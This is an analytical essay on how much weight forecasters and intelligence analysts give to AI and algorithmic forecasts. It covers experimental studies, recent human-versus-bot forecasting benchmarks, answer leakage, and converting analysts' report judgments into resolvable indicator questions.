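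When the AI highlighted the words behind its judgment, people switched to good advice 38.9 percent of the time and to bad advice 30.6 percent of the time. The difference between these rates grew from about 1.5 points to 8.3. Given the published standard errors, chance could easily explain that increase, so it is weak evidence that highlighting helped people tell good advice from bad.

A more recent example is the 2026 experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between good and bad advice. If advice is usually right, following it more often is enough to raise a score of this kind.

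Scores from different studies may not measure the same thing. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found three competing definitions of appropriate reliance. Suppose a person and an AI are both wrong at first, but the person ends up with the right answer. The traditional definition counts this as appropriate reliance because the person did not accept bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case, and a third approach labels it "beneficial under-reliance".

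Converting probabilities into yes/no answers to use these measures loses too much information. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10 percent, the machine's forecast is 70 percent, she moves to 45 percent and the event happens. She has moved more than halfway to the machine's forecast and greatly improved her Brier score. But she is still below 50 percent, so relative AI reliance would count her as having rejected correct advice.

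### When the machine and the person know the same things

If a forecaster and a machine have read the same reports, they will tend to make the same mistakes. The benchmark weight takes this into account automatically, because it comes from the outcomes. But the overlap changes what a sensible person should do before she knows them. Let a be her expected error, b the machine's, and r the correlation between their errors around the true chance. If neither forecast is systematically too high or too low, her best weight on the machine is

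(a² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

With r = 0, this reduces to the formula for independent errors. If her own forecast is typically 10 points off, the best weights are:

| Machine's typical error | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 10 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 points | 0.41 | 0.08 |

When the two forecasts' errors are independent, even the less accurate forecast deserves a good deal of weight, because it adds information. When the errors are highly correlated, she should mostly follow the more accurate forecast. Averaging two equally good forecasts, for example, reduces their typical error from 10 points to about 7 if the errors are independent, but only to 9.5 if their correlation is 0.8.

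People may not allow for the overlap between their own information and an AI's. Kovach and colleagues describe research by Agarwal and colleagues on radiologists who read X-rays with AI advice. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' judgments, they ignored this overlap and also gave the AI's advice too little weight. If the AI is less accurate than the radiologist, these errors have opposite effects on the weight given to its advice and could produce roughly the right weight by accident.

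How much agreement between a forecaster and a machine should raise confidence also depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose the base rate is 50 percent and each reaches 70 percent. If their evidence is separate, together it supports about 84 percent, but if both relied on the same news report, it supports only 70. With separate evidence, the best forecast can also fall outside the range between the two forecasts. If the forecaster says 60 percent and the machine says 70, the combined evidence supports about 78, which corresponds to a weight of 1.8 on the machine's forecast. A benchmark weight above 1 can therefore be correct, although with few questions it is probably due to chance.

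Before participants make their first forecasts, a researcher can vary the overlap by giving a random half of them the articles that a language model used. The benchmark weight, w*, will probably differ between the halves, so she should calculate it separately for each. Whether the articles raise or lower w* depends on how accurate they make the participants compared with the model.

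## Whether results hold for professional analysts and for newer machines

HFC's weight of about 0.14 came from unpaid volunteers who saw a line showing a time-series model's forecast. Applying that weight to an intelligence analyst who reads a language model's forecast means assuming that analysts treat advice as volunteers do and that a language model deserves about as much weight as ARIMA did, and neither assumption looks safe.

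### How national security professionals used advice

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested 70 people who worked in US national security. A government employee recruited them through national security email lists, and most were government staff or contractors. Their average age was 46, and all but three were men. The comparison group was 301 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

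Everyone answered four questions, and for each one they saw a piece of advice and then answered again:

| Question | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the person in this photograph weigh? | 163 pounds | 164 pounds | n/a |
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016? | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| Will a North American country, the EU or an EU member impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016? | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
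| Will the UK invoke Article 50, the formal step for leaving the EU, before July 2017? | 54% | Yes, on 29 March | 0.42 |

Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from people. Both descriptions were true for the three forecasts, because the numbers were averages from a public forecasting tournament and averaging is a simple algorithm. Any difference in how much weight the two groups gave the advice therefore comes from the label.

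The online workers gave the advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the 30 percent typical in research on advice. The difference between professionals and online workers (d = 0.60) was about twice the overall effect of the label (d = 0.29).

The professionals do not seem to have particularly disliked algorithms. They mostly kept their own answers whoever the advice came from, so presenting a machine forecast as a human one would probably not have changed their minds. It is also unclear whether they were defending their special knowledge, because the difference is an average over all four questions, including one about a stranger's weight, where national security experience does not help.

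The two groups differed in more than their jobs, as Logg and colleagues acknowledge. The professionals were older and could win an iPad, while the online workers could win $10. The professionals also weren't necessarily forecasters. They averaged 3.7 when asked how often they made forecasts at work, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), and the online workers averaged 2.3. But the difference in the weight the groups gave advice is large, and Logg and colleagues presumably truncated the weights here, as they did in their first experiment, which would tend to make the difference look smaller.

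The best-known finding is that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithm. The online workers' forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, but the two groups did about equally well when it was labeled as coming from humans.

This is much weaker evidence, because it depends on how three events turned out. The advice averaged a Brier score of 0.68 over the three forecasts, worse than the 0.50 from answering 50 percent each time. On the sanctions question, everybody who started above 12 percent and moved toward the advice worsened their score. If the US had waited another three days to impose sanctions, and nobody else had acted, the advice would have averaged 0.18 and looked excellent. The significance tests take the three outcomes as given, so they don't account for this. Logg and colleagues also seem to have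 compared only the groups' final scores, in which case the online workers may just have had better first forecasts. Comparing each person's first and second scores would show whether they did.

Logg and colleagues have better evidence of under-reliance from another experiment, in which 671 people made a visual estimate. Some got advice from one randomly chosen person and gave it a weight of 0.24. Others got advice from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates, and gave it 0.34. To be accurate, they should have averaged their own guess with the single person's, for a weight of 0.5, and replaced their own guess with the algorithm's estimate, for a weight of 1. So people gave the algorithm more weight than the single person, but only about a third of the weight it deserved. If professionals give advice even less weight than this, they probably under-rely on it too, at least on questions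 where they know nothing that the crowd doesn't.

### Preferring a source and using it

In their second study, Himmelstein and Budescu also offered hybrid advice, which combines human and algorithmic forecasts. Participants said they preferred it to human or algorithmic advice alone for both politics and economics, but the source of the advice did not affect how persuasive it was.

This conflicts with Logg and colleagues' finding that ordinary people give more weight to a number when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm. The label's effect was small, though, and might be smaller or absent when all the questions are geopolitical.

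Getting people to act on advice at all may be the bigger problem. *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice* (Himmelstein, 2022) summarizes three earlier studies in which people revised their forecasts only about half the time after receiving advice, whatever its source. The advice pooled many people's forecasts and would have improved accuracy on average.

All of these participants received advice without asking for it, whereas analysts often have to seek it out. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) reports two geopolitical forecasting experiments in which people chose an advisor before seeing any advice. When a hybrid human–algorithm advisor was available, they tended to choose it. The source of the advice made no difference to how they revised their forecasts, and having a hybrid available did not make them more accurate. When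 people had to pay for advice, they asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy when they did ask.

A small obstacle to using the machine might therefore help analysts by leading them to reserve it for questions where they feel unsure. But the obstacle can be too large, as it may have been with the ICPM.

### Good and bad language-model assistants

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people a language model to consult while they forecast. They recruited 1,152 participants on Prolific, an online research platform, and kept the 991 who passed an attention check and used the model at least once. On 21 November 2023, participants answered six questions about numbers that would be known at the end of December.

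The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models. The researchers gave one of these instructions describing how the best human forecasters work, and told the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

Schoenegger and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the truth, trimmed the extreme errors, and put the questions on a common scale. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the overconfident one. The assistants seem to have reduced the error by 24 and 28 percent, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

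This is odd, because the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were terrible. When the researchers asked each assistant for a direct answer, the good one was closer to the truth on all six questions:

| Question | Error of good assistant | Error of overconfident assistant | Control group's score | Score with good assistant | Score with overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
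| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing speed | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in a month | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Rubles per US dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The Bitcoin question explains much of the puzzle. Many people seem to have confused the network's computing speed with the price of a bitcoin, so their answers were far too low. Users of the overconfident assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to reduce their error. Without that question, the average errors were 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the good assistant and 0.47 with the overconfident one. These results are more plausible than those that include the question, but they need replication because Schoenegger and colleagues dropped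 it only after seeing the results.

Even then, the bad assistant made people more accurate. They may not have relied on its numbers, and discussing the question may have made them think harder. Schoenegger and colleagues lean toward a similar explanation. But people could also have relied on the numbers heavily and been right to. Suppose the true number of flights is 100,000 and someone with no idea would have guessed 10,000. If an assistant that is 46 percent too high gives an estimate of 146,000, she cuts her error from 90,000 to 46,000 by copying it. Copying this bad advice fits the definition of appropriate reliance because her own guess was worse.

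The data cannot separate these explanations or show how much weight participants gave the machine's forecasts, because they had the assistant from the start and made no forecast before using it. The similar gains don't show that people could tell good advice from bad. Trimming the extreme errors also makes the two assistants look more alike, since someone who copied an answer nearly six times too high may have been penalized little more than someone whose answer was less extreme but still far off.

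Gains like these will probably be smaller on questions that ask for a probability. A person who doesn't know whether a number is in the thousands or the millions can be wrong by any amount, so a rough idea of its size helps her a lot. An estimate of a probability can be off by at most 100 percentage points, and most people already know that a coup in a stable country is unlikely.

The results for groups are more worrying. Schoenegger and colleagues took the median answer in each group, since a crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. Without the Bitcoin question, the median's error was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate on average but nearly doubled the crowd's error, probably because people's own mistakes partly cancel, while a shared assistant pushes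 everyone the same way. With the Bitcoin question included, the overconfident assistant's group had the best median of the three, so Schoenegger and colleagues reasonably draw no firm conclusion. An agency that gives one model to a whole office should still check the accuracy of the office's pooled forecasts as well as each analyst's.

Unlike in HFC, where skilled forecasters gave the machine more weight, skill made no measurable difference to how much people gained. But the skill test had only three probability questions, so it may have been too crude to detect a difference.

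### Machines against the best human forecasters in late 2026

GPT-4 Turbo could not search the internet in that experiment, and its training data ended seven months before people used it. Current forecasting systems search for news, and the best of them are about as accurate as the best people.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters did better than the best model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. The median member of the public ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier. The institute later put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and projected that it would disappear in November 2026.

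In July, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The lack of a significant difference does not show that they are equally accurate.

The bigger weakness is that the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024. Their questions have long since resolved, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on the questions models answer now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a frozen human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the point is correct, and the institute lists the same problem among its caveats. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters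 for the fall of 2026.

Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. Its score for a yes/no question is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), using the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these averages for the ten best bots against ten professionals:

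| Season | Bots' score | If the professionals gave the true answer 60%, the bots gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.935). Progress was faster than Metaculus had expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could surpass its professionals by the middle of 2027, but the two were roughly level by the middle of 2026.

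Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, ahead of every individual bot. But an AI system won the open Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. He adds that top human forecasters already use AI in their research, so these comparisons no longer test AI against unaided people.

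These results make rough parity between the best systems and the best people quite likely, but they do not show that every AI forecast is this good. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which is equivalent to giving the true answer about 53 percent when the professionals gave it 60. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary chatbots about six months behind the specialized systems. It also describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. An analyst who has read that AI systems now match superforecasters may be using a weaker system, on a kind of question that the contests left out.

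### How much weight a better machine deserves

A low weight was defensible for SAGE's uneven mix of models. It is harder to defend for a machine that forecasts as well as a superforecaster. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are typically 15 points from the true chance and the machine's are 10 points off. The formula for combining two forecasts gives these typical errors for her final answer:

| What she does | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
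|---|---|---|
| Gives the machine a weight of 0.15 | 12.8 points | 13.6 points |
| Copies the machine | 10 points | 10 points |
| Uses the best weight | 8.3 points (weight 0.69) | 9.8 points (weight 0.86) |

If an analyst gives the machine's forecast the same weight that HFC's volunteers did, she does worse than someone who simply copies it. Her own judgment adds almost nothing to the machine's forecast when their errors overlap, as they will if both rely on the same news.

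An analyst with classified sources might be more accurate than the machine, and then a low weight could be right. If the machine is still 10 points off and their errors are independent, a weight of 0.15 is best when the analyst is typically only about 4 points off. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same weight is best when she is about 7 points off. Such accuracy is plausible for a specialist with a good source on a particular question, but much less so for an analyst's work as a whole. The professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment gave advice little weight on car sales too.

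People may not treat a language model as they treated a line on a chart, so the earlier under-reliance may not carry over to today's machines. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people gave an AI advisor a weight of 0.55, about four times HFC's figure. For the forecaster and machine in the table, that weight would be only slightly too low if their errors were independent. A new study has to measure both the observed weight and the benchmark weight again, for its own machine and participants.

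Even a good benchmark weight will go out of date. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where they say a human partner could improve a computer's play between about 1994 and 2004, but not later. If forecasting goes the same way, the benchmark weight will approach 1 on questions that depend on public information, and a study's advice to analysts could be wrong by the time the study is published. The researcher should at least report which system and version produced the forecasts, and on what dates.

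### Leaked answers

Choosing questions that resolved after a language model's training data ended keeps the answers out of that data, but a model that can search may still find an article written after the event. Filtering articles by date may not prevent this, because search tools sometimes give articles the wrong date and a page with an old date may contain newer text.

Even a small amount of leakage could explain a system's lead over human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. Its developers found leaks in 1.65 percent of search results. A forecaster who knows the answer scores close to 0 instead of about 0.11, so leaks on fewer than 3 percent of the questions could account for the system's whole 0.003 lead. The share of questions with a leak can also be much higher than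 the share of search results with one. If the system read 30 results for each question and the leaks were scattered at random, about 39 percent of questions would have at least one. In practice, leaks probably cluster on a few questions, and some reveal little about the answer.

Leakage makes the machine look more accurate than it would have been at the time. In a study of reliance, this raises the benchmark weight, so people who sensibly kept to their own forecasts look stubborn. The safest remedy is to use live questions and save each machine forecast, with the time and the pages the model read, before anyone knows the outcome.

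On live questions, an event may already have happened but not yet appear in the official source. If the model searches on Friday and a participant answered on Wednesday, its forecast may use information that was not available to her. Researchers should either generate the model's forecast shortly before each participant sees it, or show everyone the same dated forecast and limit how long they have to answer.

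### When the machine has read the crowd's forecast

Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and models can receive the current market price along with the question. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, so the model was more or less repeating them.

Most forecasters on the benchmark would have scored better by copying the market price exactly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis posted on a forum, covers 527 entrants up to 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. The Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, reaches a similar conclusion about language models over 25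 rounds of the benchmark. But it finds that superforecasters did add information in the one round with public human data. Some of the machines' apparent skill on market questions therefore probably comes from the market price.

A model that repeats a good market price gives good advice to an analyst who hasn't seen the market, but an analyst who has seen it may count the price twice. Suppose her own reading of the evidence suggests 40 percent, she sees a market at 60 percent, and she settles on 50 percent. A model then forecasts 60 percent based on the same price. If she treats this as a second opinion and moves to 55 percent, a researcher would record a weight of 0.5 on the machine's forecast, although it gave her no new information.

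*FutureEval spring results* explains that Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots in its contests so that the bots couldn't copy them. A researcher can similarly block forecasting sites and markets from the model's searches, although some market prices will still get through in news articles. Running the model with and without access to those sites would show how much its forecasts depend on them.

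Keeping participants away from the markets is harder. Where a public price exists, the researcher could show it to everyone before they give their first forecast. Any later move toward the machine's forecast is then a response to that forecast. If the machine's forecast only repeats the price, people who have already taken the price into account should not revise their own forecasts.

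## Turning a strategic judgment into questions that resolve

A researcher who wants questions close to analysts' work can take them from the analysts' own reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018) did this in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* to test whether the ICPM, the agencies' internal prediction market, gave better forecasts than the analysts' written reports.

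They used 41 reports from between October 2012 and May 2014, on more than 30 parts of the world. Each one set out the consensus of analysts from several agencies, who were among the most expert on its subject. The procedure had six steps:

1. Stastny and Lehner marked passages that contained a forecast and gave a reader enough background to put a probability on it.
2. They turned these passages into questions. In the final set of 99, they had worded 71 precisely and left 28 "fuzzy", in language close to the analysts' own.
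3. They wrote resolution rules for the precise questions.
4. The organization behind each report reviewed its questions and could edit them. The reviewers mostly worked on the definitions of vague terms.
5. The ICPM's administrators posted the questions, between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out.
6. The administrators resolved the questions, using their own discretion for the fuzzy ones.

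The set began with 105 questions. The administrators could not resolve two of them, and four more were dropped after a mistake in distributing them to readers. Passages that nobody could turn into a question never entered the study, and they probably differ from the ones that did.

### From "widespread violence" to 100 deaths in a week

The reports are secret, so Stastny and Lehner invented a passage to show their method. In it, the analysts have moderate confidence that the risk of widespread internal violence in Country X will rise over the next year. They cannot rule out that members of Group 1 will confront Group 2's militia, which could respond violently and set off widespread fighting.

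The precise question is whether there will be a lethal confrontation between the two groups before 1 January 2014, meaning one that kills at least 100 of their members within a week. Two people who disagree about everything else in Country X should be able to agree on the answer. But each change that makes this possible also creates cases where the answer misrepresents what the analysts meant:

| What the analysts wrote | What the question requires | A case that goes wrong |
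|---|---|---|
| The risk will rise | The event happens | The risk triples from 5 to 15 percent, but nothing happens |
| Internal violence | Fighting between Group 1 and Group 2 | The army massacres a third group |
| Widespread violence | 100 deaths within a week | The groups kill 60 people a week all year, so the answer is no |
| In the next year | Before 1 January 2014 | The war starts on 2 January |
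| No source named | A major news source confirms it | The fighting happens where no reporter can go |

The first change is the most damaging. The analysts claimed that a risk would rise, which could be true even if the event remained unlikely. "Moderate confidence" also describes how sure the analysts are of their assessment, not how likely the violence is.

The question also omits the analysts' explanation. They expected Group 1 to start the violence, but the question resolves yes even if Group 2 attacks first and kills 100 people.

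Even the precise wording has flaws. Stastny and Lehner require at least ten deaths on each side when they introduce the question, but leave this out of the full resolution rule, so a one-sided massacre would count only under the full rule. The rule also accepts a confrontation "on or before" 1 January and then defines "before" as ending on 31 December. These errors had no consequences because the question was an invented example, but similar errors in a real question could cause it to resolve incorrectly.

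The fuzzy version of the question is whether elements of Group 1 will seek to confront Group 2's militia. It keeps more of the analysts' meaning, but someone has to decide what counts as seeking a confrontation. The administrators resolved all 28 fuzzy questions. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to stay close to analysts' language, though it doesn't show that other administrators would have resolved them the same way.

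### How the reports did against the market

The analysts had written in words, so Stastny and Lehner needed a way to score them. They recruited five experienced analysts who had not worked on the reports. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities in a fixed order:

1. her own forecast, before reading the report
2. the imputed probability, meaning the one she thought the report implied, whatever she believed herself
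3. the imputed probability adjusted for events since the report came out
4. her own forecast again

On average, the market's probabilities were 0.302 away from the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. The imputed probabilities were 0.416 away, or 0.394 with current events added. Answering 50 percent every time would give 0.5.

The market's traders had newer information than the reports contained, but this does not seem to explain their lead. The lead was smaller on questions that the administrators posted after a longer delay, and it remained when readers took current events into account.

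Both the reports and the market gave too many warnings. The imputed probability was between 20 and 80 percent on 75 questions. If those probabilities had been accurate, about 36 of the events would have happened, but only 11 did. The analysts may have exaggerated the dangers, or the question writers may have required more severe events than the analysts had in mind. If someone reads that serious violence is likely and answers 60 percent without allowing for the requirement of 100 deaths in a week, they add an error that the analysts did not make.

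Readers often disagreed about what a report implied. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their imputed probabilities differed by 50 points or more, the equivalent of one reader inferring 20 percent and another 70. Measuring reliance with the weight formula requires a number for the advice, so when the advice is a page of prose, the researcher has to ask each reader what number she took from it.

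### Readers who moved against the report

Readers gave their own forecasts before and after reading, so the study also shows how they relied on the reports. They moved toward the imputed probability 153 times, about 80 percent of these moves, and away from it 37 times.

When readers moved their forecasts toward the report, they became more accurate 72 times and less accurate 81 times. Of the 37 moves away from the report, 32 improved accuracy. In one of those 37, a reader started at 60 percent, thought the report implied 75, and ended at 25.

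Stastny and Lehner conclude that these readers used the report's reasoning but not its forecast. Besides forecasts, the reports contained descriptions of the main causes at work, which a reader could use to reach a different conclusion. If so, the usual measure of reliance is badly misleading for this reader, who moved from 60% to 25% after seeing a forecast of 75%. Her weight on the report is (25 − 60) / (75 − 60), or about −2.3, which suggests that she strongly rejected the report, though she may have learned a great deal from it.

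This interpretation is plausible, but Stastny and Lehner go too far in calling it the only possible one. Just before giving their final forecasts, readers considered what had happened since the report came out. About 95 percent of their moves were toward the imputed probability adjusted for those developments, so most of the 37 moves against the report must have been in the direction the developments supported. Most of the forecasted events also never happened, so almost anyone who lowered a forecast would have improved it. If the 37 moves were mostly downward, 32 improvements would not be surprising.

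A researcher could test the interpretation by giving some readers only the report's explanation of causes and others only its forecasts. If the first group's accuracy improves more, the explanation helps more than the forecasts do.

### Mandel's objections

In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate ...*, Mandel (2019) argues that Stastny and Lehner actually compared the market with their five readers rather than with the reports themselves. A reader who has just written down her own forecast is unlikely to set it aside when asked what a report implies. Mandel cites research showing that judges fail to disregard inadmissible evidence even when they know they should. Working out one number from a whole report is also hard, so readers would be tempted to reuse the number they had just given.

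He found some support for this in the data. Readers' own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the forecasts they imputed to the reports. Each reader's accuracy on the two tasks correlated at 0.98, so readers who forecast well themselves also imputed more accurate forecasts to the reports. The five readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so a report's apparent accuracy would depend heavily on who had read it.

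Mandel also calculated average Brier scores that Stastny and Lehner had not published:

| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before the report | 0.194 |
| Imputed from the report | 0.252 |
| Imputed, with current events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own, after the report | 0.150 |

Before opening the report, readers working alone were already about as accurate as the market, so it is hard to credit the market's success to the wisdom of crowds. The imputed forecasts scored 0.252, no better than answering 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25. Mandel finds it odd that the readers would beat the specialists the government had chosen for each topic, and thinks the difficulty of imputing probabilities better explains the gap.

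The 0.150 in the last row needs checking. Mandel reports a standard deviation of 0.355 for it. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.150 can vary that much only if nearly all of them are 0 or 1, which would mean that readers ended at 0 or 100 percent on almost every question. This is unlikely, so the table probably contains an error. Mandel's claim that updated readers were marginally more accurate than the market depends on this row, but his comparison between the market and the readers' first forecasts does not.

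Even a real gap between the market and the reports would be difficult to explain. The market's traders chose their own questions, decided when to forecast and saw how their forecasts turned out. They were also volunteers, who may have been unusually good with numbers. Analysts who write reports usually work on assigned topics to a deadline. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts who work in the conventional way. Some analysts would answer in numbers. Others would use the seven verbal terms that the agencies have approved for expressing likelihood, and researchers would convert those terms into numbers.

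### The authors' reply

In *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) reply that two sets of forecasts about the same events will correlate even if neither influences the other. If someone guesses Toronto's average temperature for each month and then copies the forecasts from a weather site, the two lists will correlate strongly because summers are warmer than winters, even though the guesses had no effect on the copied forecasts.

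To separate the two effects, they compared each reader's imputed probabilities with other readers' personal forecasts, which could not have biased her. On average, imputed probabilities had a correlation of 0.43 with the reader's own forecasts and 0.26 with other readers' forecasts. The difference between the squares of these correlations is about 0.12, so they estimate that personal opinion accounts for roughly 12 percent of the variation in imputed probabilities.

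This is a good answer to the correlation of 0.52. The 0.98 is weak evidence too, because it comes from only five people, who answered different sets of questions. A reader with easy questions would tend to do well at both tasks.

Lehner and Stastny accept that they had not shown imputed probabilities to be reliable, but they deny that a report contains a true probability for readers to recover. Analysts who write "fair chance" may have no number in mind, and the study measured reports as readers understood them. This standard is sensible because officials who receive a report also have only its words. But the score of 0.252 reflects both how the reports were written and how they were read, so an agency can't tell from it which to improve.

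They did not explain why single readers had matched the market, so the study is good evidence that readers struggle to get accurate forecasts out of intelligence reports, but much weaker evidence that a market's crowd forecasts better than expert analysts. They suggested a step that would help under either interpretation: before publishing a report, analysts could ask a few colleagues what probabilities it implies and rewrite the passages where the answers differ widely.

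### What one indicator can tell

The question about 100 deaths is narrower than the judgment about Country X, but its answer is still evidence about that judgment. A resolvable question chosen to provide such evidence is called an indicator question. How much its answer should change the judgment depends on how likely the event is if the judgment is true, compared with if it is false.

Suppose an analyst gives a 50 percent chance to the judgment that a government is preparing for war. She thinks it has a 60 percent chance of calling up reservists by June if the judgment is true, and a 30 percent chance if it is false, since governments also call up reservists for exercises. By Bayes' rule, if the call-up happens, the probability of the judgment becomes

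(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

and if it does not happen,

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.36

So one resolved indicator cannot settle who was right about the judgment. If one colleague started at 80 percent and another at 20, they should move to 89 and 33 percent after a call-up, and they would still disagree about as much as before.

A machine forecast for the indicator should usually change the judgment even less. The analyst's figures imply a 45 percent chance of a call-up before the deadline. If she adopts a machine forecast of 65 percent, her probability for the judgment should rise only from 50 to 56 percent, assuming that the machine's evidence bears on war only through the call-up. She could fully adopt the machine's forecast for the indicator and still be right to leave her written assessment almost unchanged.

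### Clusters of indicators

The usual remedy is to ask many indicator questions about the same judgment. Policymakers might want to know whether China will become more aggressive, but a tournament cannot use that question as it stands. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock (2015) of the Good Judgment Project suggests asking instead whether China will try to block US naval forces in part of the Western Pacific, clash with Japan around disputed islands, or move against the Philippines at Second Thomas Shoal. He would add questions on subjects such as Chinese defense spending and drone sales. Each answer reveals little, but the answers together could make one view of China's intentions more plausible than another.

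Ten indicators as strong as the call-up could do this. If the judgment is true, six of the ten events should happen, which would raise its probability from 50 percent to 87 percent. If it is false, three should happen, which would lower the probability from 50 percent to 14 percent.

These figures assume that the indicators are independent once we know whether the judgment is true, and China's actions probably aren't. A single collision at sea could lead to both a naval standoff and a larger defense budget. If all ten questions depended entirely on the same event, they would provide no more evidence than one, and the probability would reach only 67 percent.

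In the discussion, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that a country may take each of these steps for its own short-term reasons, so they may not add up to greater aggression. Tetlock agreed, but said that the steps still shift the probabilities. Those short-term reasons affect the size of the shift. If the call-up were 60 percent likely before a war and 55 percent likely otherwise, seeing it would move the judgment from 50 percent to only 52.

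Someone also has to supply those likelihoods, and people who disagree about the judgment may disagree about them too. Tetlock proposes that the opposing camps write the questions, say in advance how far each answer would change their minds, and forecast the other camp's questions as well as their own. This would make it more embarrassing for the losers to claim afterwards that an indicator never mattered, although nothing would force them to change their minds. He expected well-known pundits to stay away, because their followers already assume they would win.

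He also described a proposal from Drazen Prelec of MIT that keeps the vague wording. Forecasters would predict whether a panel of experts will conclude, at the end of the following year, that Russia has become more aggressive. The panel's verdict resolves the question without anyone having to define "aggressive". But if the experts are wrong, a forecaster who correctly predicted their verdict still gets a good score.

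### Foretell's three futures

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version of Tetlock's clusters on Foretell, the platform that later became INFER. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) began with three scenarios for 2025. They split each into trends, such as rising tension between the US and China, and chose published figures to represent each trend. About 1,000 forecasters, mostly graduate students, then predicted those figures.

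For each figure, Page and colleagues measured how far the crowd expected it to depart from its past trend:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection from past data) / width of the projection's 95 percent interval

The crowd expected US trade with China in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that by the interval's width of $156 billion gives a departure of about 0.9 in the direction of greater tension. The departures for the other three signs of tension were 1.1 for fewer visas for Chinese nationals with exceptional skills, 0.5 for a less favorable American view of China, and 0 for more Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. The average of the four was 0.6, but it would be 0.8 if trade had half of the total weight and the incursions a tenth.

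The method shows where the crowd expects a surprise, but not what would cause it or which scenario it supports. Trade with China could fall because of a pandemic as well as political tension. Rising tension was also part of two of the three scenarios, so it could not help to choose between those two. The largest departure by far, 5.2, was for remote software jobs, which belonged to the scenario of falling tension, even though Page and colleagues thought the crowd was moving away from that scenario. They sensibly declined to combine the figures into one score per scenario, since errors in choosing and weighting them would have multiplied.

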